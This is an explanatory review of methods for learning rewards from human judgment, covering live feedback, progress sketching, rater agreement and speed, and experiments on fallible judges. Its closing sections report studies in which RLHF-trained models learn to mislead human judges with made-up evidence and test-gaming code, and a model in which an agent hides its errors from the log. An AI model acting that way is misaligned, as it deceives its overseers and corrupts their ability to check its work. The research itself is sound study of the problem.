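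The agent first learned to imitate human players, and the team then trained it with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Practising with live people would have taken far too long, so the software replayed what a person had said and done in a recording while the agent acted freely. The replayed person could not respond to the agent, so the agent had little chance to learn real conversation.

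### How much the agent improved

In live tests, people gave the trained agent instructions for five minutes and judged whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the success rate for people in the same role. People in that role therefore succeeded roughly 96% of the time, so the agent failed about three times as often.

The agent trained with both imitation and the learned reward did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone, and finished tasks sooner. On a scripted test where the agent had to put one object next to another, imitation had stopped improving results, and adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. A program checked the outcome of that test, so the gain can't come from the agent learning to look successful to people. The agent also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

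The team trained another agent on hand-written rewards for six scripted tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly in 162 human-judged scenarios drawn from sessions where people were trying to challenge the agent. This shows how little a few scripted rewards cover. It is weaker evidence about human judgment itself, since the marks covered a far wider range of instructions than the six tasks.

In a smaller experiment, the team tested whether the process could be repeated. People asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, raters marked the episodes, and the team used the marks to train a reward model and then a new agent. People then asked the new agent to build towers in another 66,000 episodes, and the team updated the reward model with marks from those episodes and trained a second agent. Each agent was better than the last, and the second scored higher than people did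 on the same test. The second round used newer data and more of it, so it isn't possible to tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving things around. This is surprising if the gains depend on ease of judging, because it is very easy to check whether there is a purple rocket in the room. The training may be the cause, since the team gave language a fifth of the weight it gave movement in reinforcement learning, and the replayed person couldn't answer the agent's questions.

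The experiment also does not fully establish the case for marking moments. Episodes had 1.2 raters on average, so the team had little opportunity to check whether different people would mark the same moments. The team ran no controlled comparison between marking moments and comparing whole episodes. Its view that whole interactions are too different to compare is plausible, but it comes from experience with the set-up rather than a test.

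### Why local marks can make an agent short-sighted

The team warns that people may mostly mark what is easy to judge in the moment, and that an agent trained on such marks may neglect long-term consequences. Suppose the bedroom shelf is full, and the agent has to take something off it before the duck will fit. A rater may see only an agent handling the wrong object. If raters often mark this as a mistake, the agent will be less likely to do it, even when nothing else works.

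The loss makes this worse because a mark shows whether the agent made progress or a mistake, but not how large it was. Picking up the duck and placing it on the shelf count equally, although only the second completes the task. The learned differences in utility can still vary in size, but they depend on how consistently raters mark an event, which is not the same as how much it matters. The software also skips pairs that span long stretches with both progress and mistakes, although these would help show whether a temporary setback was worth it.

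The reinforcement learning settings also give more weight to near-term rewards. With the team's discount factor of 0.96, a reward 17 steps away counts half as much as one now, so giving up 1 unit of utility immediately is worthwhile only if the agent gains more than 2 units 17 steps later.

Raters could scroll ahead to see whether a detour had worked before marking it, though the paper does not report how often they did. The team suggests collecting judgments of longer stretches, but notes that the agent would then get feedback less often.

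### Feedback given live

Before and after the 2022 experiment, other researchers had people give feedback while the agent was acting. The best-known early method is TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. The trainer watches and sends positive or negative signals, a model learns to predict them, and the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted signal. The agent is designed not to plan ahead, so the trainer has to consider later consequences when judging each action. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to deep networks and stored past signals so that the network could learn from each one many times.

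Live feedback always arrives late. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a signal arrived. TAMER spreads each signal over the actions in that window. MacGlashan and colleagues instead assigned it to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before that.

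Speed matters more with live feedback than with recordings, because a live trainer who needs five seconds to judge an action may end up praising the wrong one. With a recorded clip, the same delay only makes the judgment take longer.

A harder problem is that trainers' standards change as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, each group saw the dog take a different route: one through the forbidden squares, one that was safe but slow, or the best one. In the third round, the dog took the slow route for every group. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

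| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Took the slow route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

Participants praised the same step when it followed bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise. The researchers had told them beforehand how good their dog was, which may have strengthened the effect. But a reward model that assumes each action has a fixed value would treat this feedback as contradictory.

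MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people are reporting what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as usual, and $V(s)$ is the total to expect if it acts as usual from $s$ onward. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle one has an advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, of about +5. Once the agent has learned to take the best, the middle one's advantage is about −5, even though the trainer's values haven't changed.

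Their algorithm, COACH, uses the signals directly to make recent actions more or less likely, without a reward model. If a trainer stops praising something the agent already does well, the agent's behaviour doesn't change. But in TAMER, weaker praise can make the agent unlearn a behaviour. The researchers rewarded a wheeled robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then later rewarded it just once for doing the same. That single reward lowered the predicted value of staying still, and the robot drove off.

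COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER taught it only the three simpler ones. One of the paper's authors did all the training, so the results show what an expert can do with the method. COACH needs the trainer to stay present because it has no reward model to replace the trainer's feedback.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested live feedback in *GUIDE* with 50 people who had no experience of the task. Participants moved a mouse over a scale to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment, and the software added this value to the game's own reward. After ten minutes, a network trained to imitate the participant's feedback took over for another ten. Because people's feedback lagged behind the agent's behaviour, the researchers matched it to what the agent had done two seconds earlier in a bowling game and one second earlier in two maze games.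 They chose these intervals by testing on themselves.

The feedback hardly helped in bowling, but in the maze games it raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same algorithm without human feedback. The average trainer's agent also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. But that version learned from human feedback alone, while GUIDE also used the game's reward, so the mouse interface may account for only part of that gap.

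The network that takes over is built on the assumption that a person's feedback depends only on the situation and the action, which the virtual dog experiment contradicts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people's criteria often change during training, but their network has no input for the agent's earlier performance. They also found that people with higher scores on tests such as mental rotation trained better agents. The strength of this relationship is unclear because the paper gives a correlation of 7.522, and correlations can't exceed 1.

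### Drawing a progress curve

A person can also judge a long recording by drawing a curve over it. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people scroll through videos of a robot arm and draw a curve showing how close it was to its goal, from 0 to 1. Points in a green band at the top meant the robot had succeeded. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

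The curves contain more information than marks because they show how large each step forward or back is. But people often disagreed on the overall scale, even though they agreed on which moments in a video were better, so the researchers mainly used the order. If a person had drawn one frame more than 0.2 above another in the same video, the reward model had to score it at least 0.1 higher. A separate part of the loss taught the model which frames counted as success. Because people's sense of scale is unreliable, asking raters how much each mark matters may not fix the 2022 method.

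The researchers drew curves for 894 videos of lifting a block and 1,201 of stacking one block on another, each up to 20 seconds long. They then used the learned rewards to label all 37,900 episodes in the dataset, including those recorded for other tasks. They trained policies without running the robot. Under normal conditions, the policies lifted the block in 80% of tests and stacked it in 60%. With unfamiliar objects, these rates fell to 50% and 40%.

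Early policies often learned behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. People drew curves for some episodes of this behaviour, and the team retrained the reward model, usually two or three times per task. In a separate experiment, a robot learned within eight hours to plug in a USB stick with a success rate above 80%. It started from 100 demonstrations with curves, and a person added about 65 more curves during training.

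Cabi and colleagues note that curves don't suit tasks where speed matters or where movements repeat, such as walking, because these tasks have no steady progress to draw. Comparisons of short clips had worked well for such tasks. So the best form of judgment depends on whether people can see a task getting closer to an end point.

### How robot learning changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects ask people for fewer judgments of individual moments. In RECAP, a method developed by the company Physical Intelligence, a person mainly says whether each attempt succeeded. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues used it in *π\*0.6* (2025) to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot loses one point for each step and many more if it fails. A network learns from finished attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. The software then labels each action good or bad according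 to whether it improved the predicted outcome, and trains the policy on both kinds of action, with the label as an input. When the trained robot is working, the software always sets the label to "good".

This largely avoids the problem of short-sighted raters. If taking something off a full shelf leads to success sooner, the network can learn that it was a good move, even if it looked bad at the time. On the hardest tasks, training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that usually made it fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time, with no human corrections.

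The method needs many attempts, because a single verdict doesn't show which action caused a failure. It also needs an outcome that people can judge at the end, such as a folded shirt. For harder tasks, an operator can take over when the robot goes wrong. RECAP always treats these corrections as good actions, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always correct well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adopts the same rule for humanoid robots in shops. The robot therefore learns human judgment partly through demonstrations, and a bad correction would teach it a bad habit.

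Other projects still ask about moments but simplify the question. In *ARM* (2026), people look at two moments in a recording and say whether the robot is progressing, going backwards or standing still. *ARM* uses these answers instead of scores from 0 to 1 because scores are tiring to give and people disagree about them. A model trained on the first human answers then labels the rest of the recordings. The answers closely resemble the 2022 marks, but have the advantage of making "standing still" explicit. In 2022, an unmarked stretch could mean that nothing had happened or that the rater had missed it.

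Researchers have also returned to having people compare whole attempts, which is possible when a robot repeats the same task. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) has people compare two full recordings on separate qualities that they can name in their own words, so they can say that one attempt was faster and the other gentler without having to weigh speed against gentleness. *CLIFT* (2026) avoids labelling every step because of the expense, and instead uses a small number of human comparisons to choose among rewards proposed by a vision-language model.

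Some general-purpose reward models need even less new human judgment. *Robometer* (2026) learns from estimates of progress and comparisons between recordings, without extra human preference labels. *RoboReward* (2026) trains a model to grade finished attempts from 1 to 5, and people checked every example in its test set.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such automatic judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best were good at picking out the most complete attempt at a task but much worse at following what happened during an attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall score for telling progress from setbacks, but recognised only 36% of setbacks when comparing pairs of frames and 24% when given a video's frames in order. The smaller RoboReward model was good at selecting successful attempts but recognised only 4% of setbacks.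 Most judges tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task when the two diverged.

Automatic judges can be short-sighted too. Liang and colleagues point out that a model that measures how close the scene looks to the goal may treat a necessary detour as a step backwards. Their own reference labels came from people who went through each recording frame by frame and marked completions, failed attempts and reversals. The marking was similar to that in the 2022 experiment, except that written rules for each task determined when an event added or removed credit.

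## How long judging takes and how far raters agree, task by task

Raters can compare two short Atari clips in about five seconds, but going through a robot recording frame by frame takes far longer. In recent studies, slower judgments haven't been consistently more reliable, so designers can't count on getting better judgments by paying for more of raters' time.

Several studies asked professionals to judge professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare work such as slide decks and spreadsheets, some of it by AI models and some by people. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal documents. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers compared plans and code for testing AI agents. In *MKA* (2026), raters checked professional documents against pass-or-fail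 criteria. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged comments from peer reviews.

Other studies asked people to judge what AI agents had done. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), six people picked the better of two customer-service conversations. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated clips of simulated robots. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), graduate students checked whether agents had completed long tasks on a computer. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), students looked for the step where a failed run went wrong.

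The table adds three tasks from earlier sections. Cells are blank where there is no comparable figure.

| Task | Time per judgment | Agreement between raters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari clips, better of two (Ibarz and colleagues) | 4.8 seconds | | 90–95% |
| Legal documents, better of two (Yang and colleagues) | 1.9 minutes | 66%, with the majority of the others | 67% |
| Legal documents, scored by rubric (Yang and colleagues) | 4.7 minutes | | 54% |
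| Reddit summaries, better of two (Stiennon and colleagues) | about 2 minutes or more | 69% | 77% |
| Professional work, better of two (Patwardhan and colleagues) | over an hour | 71% | |
| Plans and code for testing agents (*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*) | 68 minutes for five questions | | |
| Chat answers, same person three days later (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | | 68% | |
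| Customer-service conversations, better of two (Chang and colleagues) | | 68% | 73%, for the majority of three |
| Robot clips: did it do the task? (*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*) | | correlation 0.83 | correlation 0.26 to 0.78 |
| Robot clips: did it look natural? (same study) | | correlation 0.54 | |
| Computer tasks: did the agent finish? (Hu and colleagues) | | 89–99% | |
| Agent logs: at which step did the failure begin? (Zhang and colleagues) | | 40% | |
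| Review comments: correct? (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*) | | 86% | |
| Review comments: how significant? (same study) | | 60% | |
| Professional documents, pass or fail on one criterion (*MKA*) | | 99.8% | |

The standard for accuracy differs in almost every row. It is the game's score for Atari, the researchers' own verdict for summaries, and a benchmark's score for robots. For legal documents and customer-service conversations, it is the level of quality the researchers told the AI to produce.

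Slower judgments were not consistently more reliable across these tasks. The lawyers took about two minutes per comparison and the *GDPval* experts more than an hour, yet their agreement was similar. The Atari raters took five seconds and were right at least 90% of the time. Raters nearly always agreed on whether an agent had finished a task of about sixty steps. The study gives no times for this, but judging it means reading the whole record, which must take minutes.

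The hour was not necessarily wasted, since hard questions take longer, and the *GDPval* experts might have agreed even less if they had hurried.

### Agreement that chance would produce anyway

The percentages in the table are hard to compare because some questions are easier to agree on by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agreed, and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed if each had given the same mix of answers at random. A score of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed.

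After correcting for chance, scientists agreed about as well on whether a peer-review comment was correct as on how significant it was. Raw agreement was 86% for correctness and 60% for significance, but the kappas were 0.28 and 0.31. The scientists accepted nearly every comment as correct, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on correctness. If both scientists in a pair were equally critical, these figures imply that out of 100 comments they both accepted about 82, both rejected about 4 and split on the other 14, so when one called a comment wrong, the other usually disagreed.

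Kappa can understate agreement here because it attributes a shared tendency to answer "correct" to chance, even if most comments really are correct. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance in a way that makes more allowance for lopsided answers, is 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. The low kappa is more relevant to reward learning, because a reward model has to learn what a bad comment looks like, and the scientists rarely agreed on which ones were bad.

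Agreement among the *MKA* raters remains high after correcting for chance. All three gave the same verdict on 99.7% of criteria, compared with about 58% expected by chance. Each criterion was a factual check, such as whether a computed value fell within a stated tolerance or a required field was present. Someone had already done the difficult work of deciding what a good document must contain.

### Whether an agent finished, and where it went wrong

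Judging a long computer task also becomes easier once someone has written a checklist. In Hu and colleagues' work, graduate students read the instruction, every action and the screenshots, then marked each item on the list as pass or fail. A run counted as complete only if it passed every item.

The list matters because a failed run can look fine. One agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar and invite people to them. It created the events in the computer's own calendar application instead. Anyone glancing at the screen would see five events, but the shared calendar was empty and nobody had received an invitation.

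Two students agreed on whether the agent had completed its task in 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% of runs by three different agents. The third agent completed only about 5% of its tasks, so the students would have agreed on most of its runs by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88, 0.77 and 0.86 for the three agents, which is strong agreement.

Finding the cause of a failure is much harder. For *LongRCA Bench*, 22 computer science students read failed runs that averaged 156 steps. They had to name the earliest step that introduced a decisive error, meaning one that was relevant to the failure and that no later step repaired. In one run, a team of AI agents was planning a trip. At step 73, one agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected the food and activity budget, but the wrong hotel total stayed in the final plan.

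To find step 73, a reader has to notice that the hotel total is wrong, trace it back through every plan that repeated it, and decide whether the agent that wrote it made the mistake or followed a faulty instruction. The other error in the budget is a distraction because a later step corrected it.

When two students read the same run, they named exactly the same step 40% of the time. They were within five steps of each other 50% of the time and more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. Allowing five steps of leeway adds only ten percentage points, so most of their disagreements were about which error had caused the failure rather than where the same error began. They agreed on which agent was responsible 66% of the time.

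Still, 40% agreement is far above chance. Two people picking at random from 156 steps would match less than 1% of the time, so the chance-corrected figure is also about 0.40. That is slightly higher than the average kappa of 0.35 for choosing the better of two customer-service conversations, where random guesses would match 50% of the time. The students' question had many possible answers, and a wrong answer could be very far from the right one, so their low raw agreement does not mean they were especially careless.

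The cause is so hard to find partly because mistakes often show up late. In Hu and colleagues' failed runs, mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. Most were errors of perception or planning, or wrong decisions about when to stop, and these left the screen looking normal.

This favours asking raters to judge the outcome, as Physical Intelligence did with its laundry-folding robots, rather than to find what went wrong within a long record. It also raises a weaker doubt about the marks in DeepMind's 2022 experiment, where raters could see at once that the wrong object had been picked up, unlike a misread hotel price.

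### What a robot video leaves out

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* studies systems in which a language model writes the reward function for a simulated robot, trains a policy on it and then revises the function. To see whether high benchmark scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 clips without knowing which method had trained each robot. They used five-point scales for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it moved the way the rater expected).

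The two people's ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. These figures are rough because they come from the few clips both people rated, 24 for completion and 17 for naturalness. The comparison with the benchmarks covers all 257 clips. Average scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | What the robot does | Correlation of human completion ratings with the benchmark | Average human rating | Average benchmark score |
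|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | An arm presses buttons and opens drawers | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, hop, swim or balance | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Assistax | An arm helps a person, for example by scratching an itch | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The match on Meta-World is good because people can see whether a drawer is open or shut. Assistax measures how often the tool is on its target with the right contact force, and neither is easy to see. From the camera's distance, a tool just above the skin looks much like one touching it. The raters gave credit for a plausible arm pose, so their average was almost twice the benchmark's.

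Force is even harder to see than contact, because a stiff arm looks much the same whether it presses lightly or hard. In one clip that scored well on the reward supplied with Assistax, the robot scratched the patient's arm and at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

Speed is also hard to judge, because a viewer has to track how far the body's centre moves against the background in a given time. When a badly trained robot flails, its limbs move a lot without carrying it forward, so the viewer has to ignore most of the movement. A viewer can tell which of two robots is faster when they are side by side, but may not know whether a single robot is close to its target of one metre per second.

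The low correlation on HumanoidBench is probably due to the benchmark's reward formula, which was less trustworthy here than the raters' quick judgements. The formula rewards staying upright and moving forward, and the trained robots earned some of that reward by thrashing about in a way that neither rater accepted as walking. The researchers also hand-wrote two policies that earned a similar reward by hopping backwards and rocking in place. Of 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73.

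The uncertainty ranges are wide, 0.00 to 0.76 for Assistax and 0.04 to 0.47 for HumanoidBench, so the order of the bottom two means little.

### What professionals do with two minutes or an hour

The lawyers' results are the most informative in the first table because they include time, agreement and accuracy for the same task. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by asking for more or less precision, completeness and so on. The lawyers compared documents in pairs for some tasks, and for others they scored each document against a detailed rubric written by legal experts.

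Comparing documents was faster and more accurate than scoring them with a rubric. Lawyers preferred the document intended to be better 67% of the time, while their rubric scores put it ahead only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap widened when the researchers pooled all the lawyers' answers for each task. The order produced from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended one, while the order from rubric scores had 0.15. The errors in the comparisons largely cancelled out, as random errors should.

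The rubrics did badly partly because documents of different quality often earned the same points. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. The rubrics may also have measured something other than what the researchers had varied, so the result does not show that rubrics are worse in general.

But the lawyers may have been quick because the better documents were usually longer, which gave them a shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that holds for all the comparisons, the lawyers would have been right only about 56% of the time without length as a cue. Length can be a reasonable cue, since a thorough legal analysis takes more words to cover more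 exceptions. But a reward model trained on these comparisons would learn to favour length, and a policy can make its answers longer without improving the analysis.

The *GDPval* experts had no such time pressure. They read the request and its reference files, compared the finished work and wrote detailed reasons for their choice. Judging took about an hour, which is far from quick, but the tasks had taken professionals 9.5 hours on average. This fits the assumption by Leike and colleagues that evaluating is easier than doing.

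The experts agreed only 71% of the time, partly because many of the choices were close. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in cases where it had lost to a person's. These experts rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time, acceptable but weaker roughly half the time, and better than the person's 23% of the time.

The experts also weighed several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a grader who cares more about layout will choose differently from one who cares more about accuracy. GPT-5's PDFs often contained stray black squares. When the researchers gave it instructions, mostly about formatting, to check its work more carefully, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

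### Error or taste

Raters may disagree because at least one of them is mistaken, because they want different things, or because they give different numbers to the same judgement. The robot clips provide some evidence of each, because the two raters sometimes saw a clip again without warning.

For completion, a rater gave the same clip the same score 84% of the time, but the two raters matched each other only 42% of the time. They ranked the clips in much the same order, so they were probably using the scale differently, a problem that comparisons avoid. For naturalness, ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.71, and ratings by different people 0.54. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from each rater's own inconsistency. The rest suggests that the two had different ideas of natural movement, but the evidence is weak because so few clips were repeated.

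Some disagreement between raters may matter less than it seems from the numbers. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with business-school grading experience often gave different marks to the same answer. When they saw an automated grader's marks, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. They may have been deferring to the marks they were shown, but an essay could also plausibly have a range of reasonable marks.

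Raters' confidence helps to identify unreliable judgments, though not very well. On the customer-service conversations, raters agreed considerably more when all three felt certain. For the robots, high-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark, but low-confidence ratings were slightly closer than medium-confidence ones, and the differences could be due to chance. Agreement also depended on who the raters were. With the same instructions, one pair agreed on 81% of the conversations and another on 56%.

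None of these checks can detect a mistake that raters share, such as thinking an arm is touching a patient's skin when it is only hovering above. Detecting such a mistake requires information from outside the video, in this case from a force sensor.

A reward model also can't distinguish rater error from differences in taste. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The learned reward gap is the same whatever the reason for the disagreement, and a policy that maximises reward will always produce A. Everyone gets the better answer if A is correct and the minority misread the question, but if A is formal and B is friendly, 40% of people get the style they like less every time.

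## Experiments on judges who lack time, information or hindsight

A rater who judges a policy's answers well at one point in training may judge later answers badly, because training keeps shifting them toward whatever raters approve of. Several studies have tested how well judges do when they also lack time, information or hindsight, using tasks where the researchers knew the right answer.

### More time for the same question

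The most direct way to study haste is to ask someone a question, then ask it again after giving them more time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, did this with two tasks. In one, people estimated whether a quantity was below some figure, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it over the next 60 seconds and again over a further 180. In the other task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true. They could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected 18,577 answers to the estimation questions from 619 people, and 7,974 answers about politicians' statements from 594 people.

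Early answers were often 50%, and people became more confident in one direction or the other as they thought. The slow answers were significantly more accurate, but the improvement was smaller than the researchers had expected.

The questions suggest a reason. One asks whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1.45, is less than 15 million. Anyone who knows that Moscow has more than 12 million people can see almost at once that it isn't. Another asks whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles, and someone who has no idea of the distance won't work it out in four minutes. Extra time probably matters most for questions between these extremes. The design may also have understated the benefit of extra time, since people were revising their own first answers and could stop early.

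Evans and colleagues wanted to train software to predict slow judgments from fast ones, so that developers could collect many fast judgments and only a few slow ones. But the researchers concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea. They could hardly distinguish differences between people from noise, and the algorithms could not make much use of differences between questions.

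These results are fairly encouraging for quick judgment. A hurried person who answers "50%" is admitting they don't know, and that answer does little harm to a reward model because it favours neither option. But no AI had been trained to win these people's approval, although some of the politicians had presumably learned how to win it.

### Judging a policy that has trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a language model's answers from before and after the model's reinforcement learning, and checked the judgments against known correct answers.

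In the first task, the model answered questions about long passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. For each question, it had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer. The second task was to write a short program, which counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task. They had first dropped candidates who did badly or carelessly in a trial round. Each task had 250 questions. Judges had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw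 the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. One was trained on the judgments of people who assessed answers and arguments without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the set. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with the human judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the judges correlated with each other (0.63).

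In all three cases, judges approved of more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely rose.

| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
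| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it. In the first row, judges ended up less accurate than a coin flip.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the judges in the three cases, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because judges used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained models with the true answers as the reward, correctness improved and the acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The misleading answers therefore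 came from the flawed reward and are not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more coherent, and the evidence it quoted or made up looked more relevant. The programs became harder to read and better at passing simple tests, including tests the judges had written themselves. Judges were also more often fully confident in wrong answers to the reading questions, which is much more harmful to a reward model than the honest "50%" in the study by Evans and colleagues.

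Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their experiment cannot show whether the judges needed more time. The largest rise in accepted wrong answers, 24.1 points, came after training with a reward model built from judgments that people had made without a time limit; only the final evaluation was timed. More time in that evaluation might have exposed more of the mistakes, but unhurried judgments in the training data had not kept the policy from learning to make them.

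Missing information may matter as much as missing time. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answer options as the reading model's input, but not the passage. The passage is also missing from the listed inputs of the reward model trained on untimed judgments. If those lists are complete, the policy could learn to guess better from the wording of the options or to argue better, but not to read more carefully, and the reward model could not check its arguments against the text. This set-up is harsher than most real uses, where a model can usually read the document it answers questions about. The programming result avoids this problem, but it is based on only ten judges and a reward that did not come from a person, and the rise in the judges' error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

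These results don't contradict the claim that quick, intuitive judgments can improve an agent, because the judgments here were neither quick nor intuitive. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and the judges had three minutes. Even before the model's training, they were wrong about the answers to the reading questions more than 40% of the time. The experiment shows how badly training can go when developers rely on human approval for a task that people can't judge quickly and intuitively. Approval rose in every case, so a developer who had only the judges' verdicts would have concluded that the training had worked.

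Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong answers with a detector that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used the method to identify flawed programs almost perfectly when a model had been deliberately trained to sabotage its code. It did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

### Seeing only part of what happened

A judge with unlimited time can still be fooled if the evidence isn't there to see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what a policy learns from such a judge. In their model, the rater sees an observation $O(s)$ of what happened, $s$, and forms a belief about everything that could have produced it. The reward model then learns

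$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

where $G(s')$ is the true value of a possible course of events $s'$, and $B$ is the probability the rater gives it after seeing the observation. In other words, the reward model learns how good things look, and a policy trained on it maximises appearances.

The main example is an agent that installs two pieces of software, a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA as well adds 10, while a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. Hiding a failure this way subtracts another point, because the rater would object if they knew.

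If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, either the agent never tried to install CUDA or it tried, failed and hid the failure. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely. The first is worth 1 and the second −5, so the rater values the log at −2, the average. An openly reported failure is worth −4, and the rater values it at −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2 points but lowers the true value by 1.

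If installing CUDA works half the time, the agent's three sensible options compare as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy reports its errors, but training on the rater's judgments selects the one that hides them. This happens even though the rater already assumes a 50% chance that silence means a hidden failure. In this example, training would favour honest reporting only if the rater put that chance above 83%, because below that level silence looks better to them than an admitted failure.

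A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, they value stopping at −4.4, although its true value is 1. Attempting the installation and leaving any errors visible has an average value of −2.5, which the rater judges correctly. The policy therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the log then shows that no failure was hidden.

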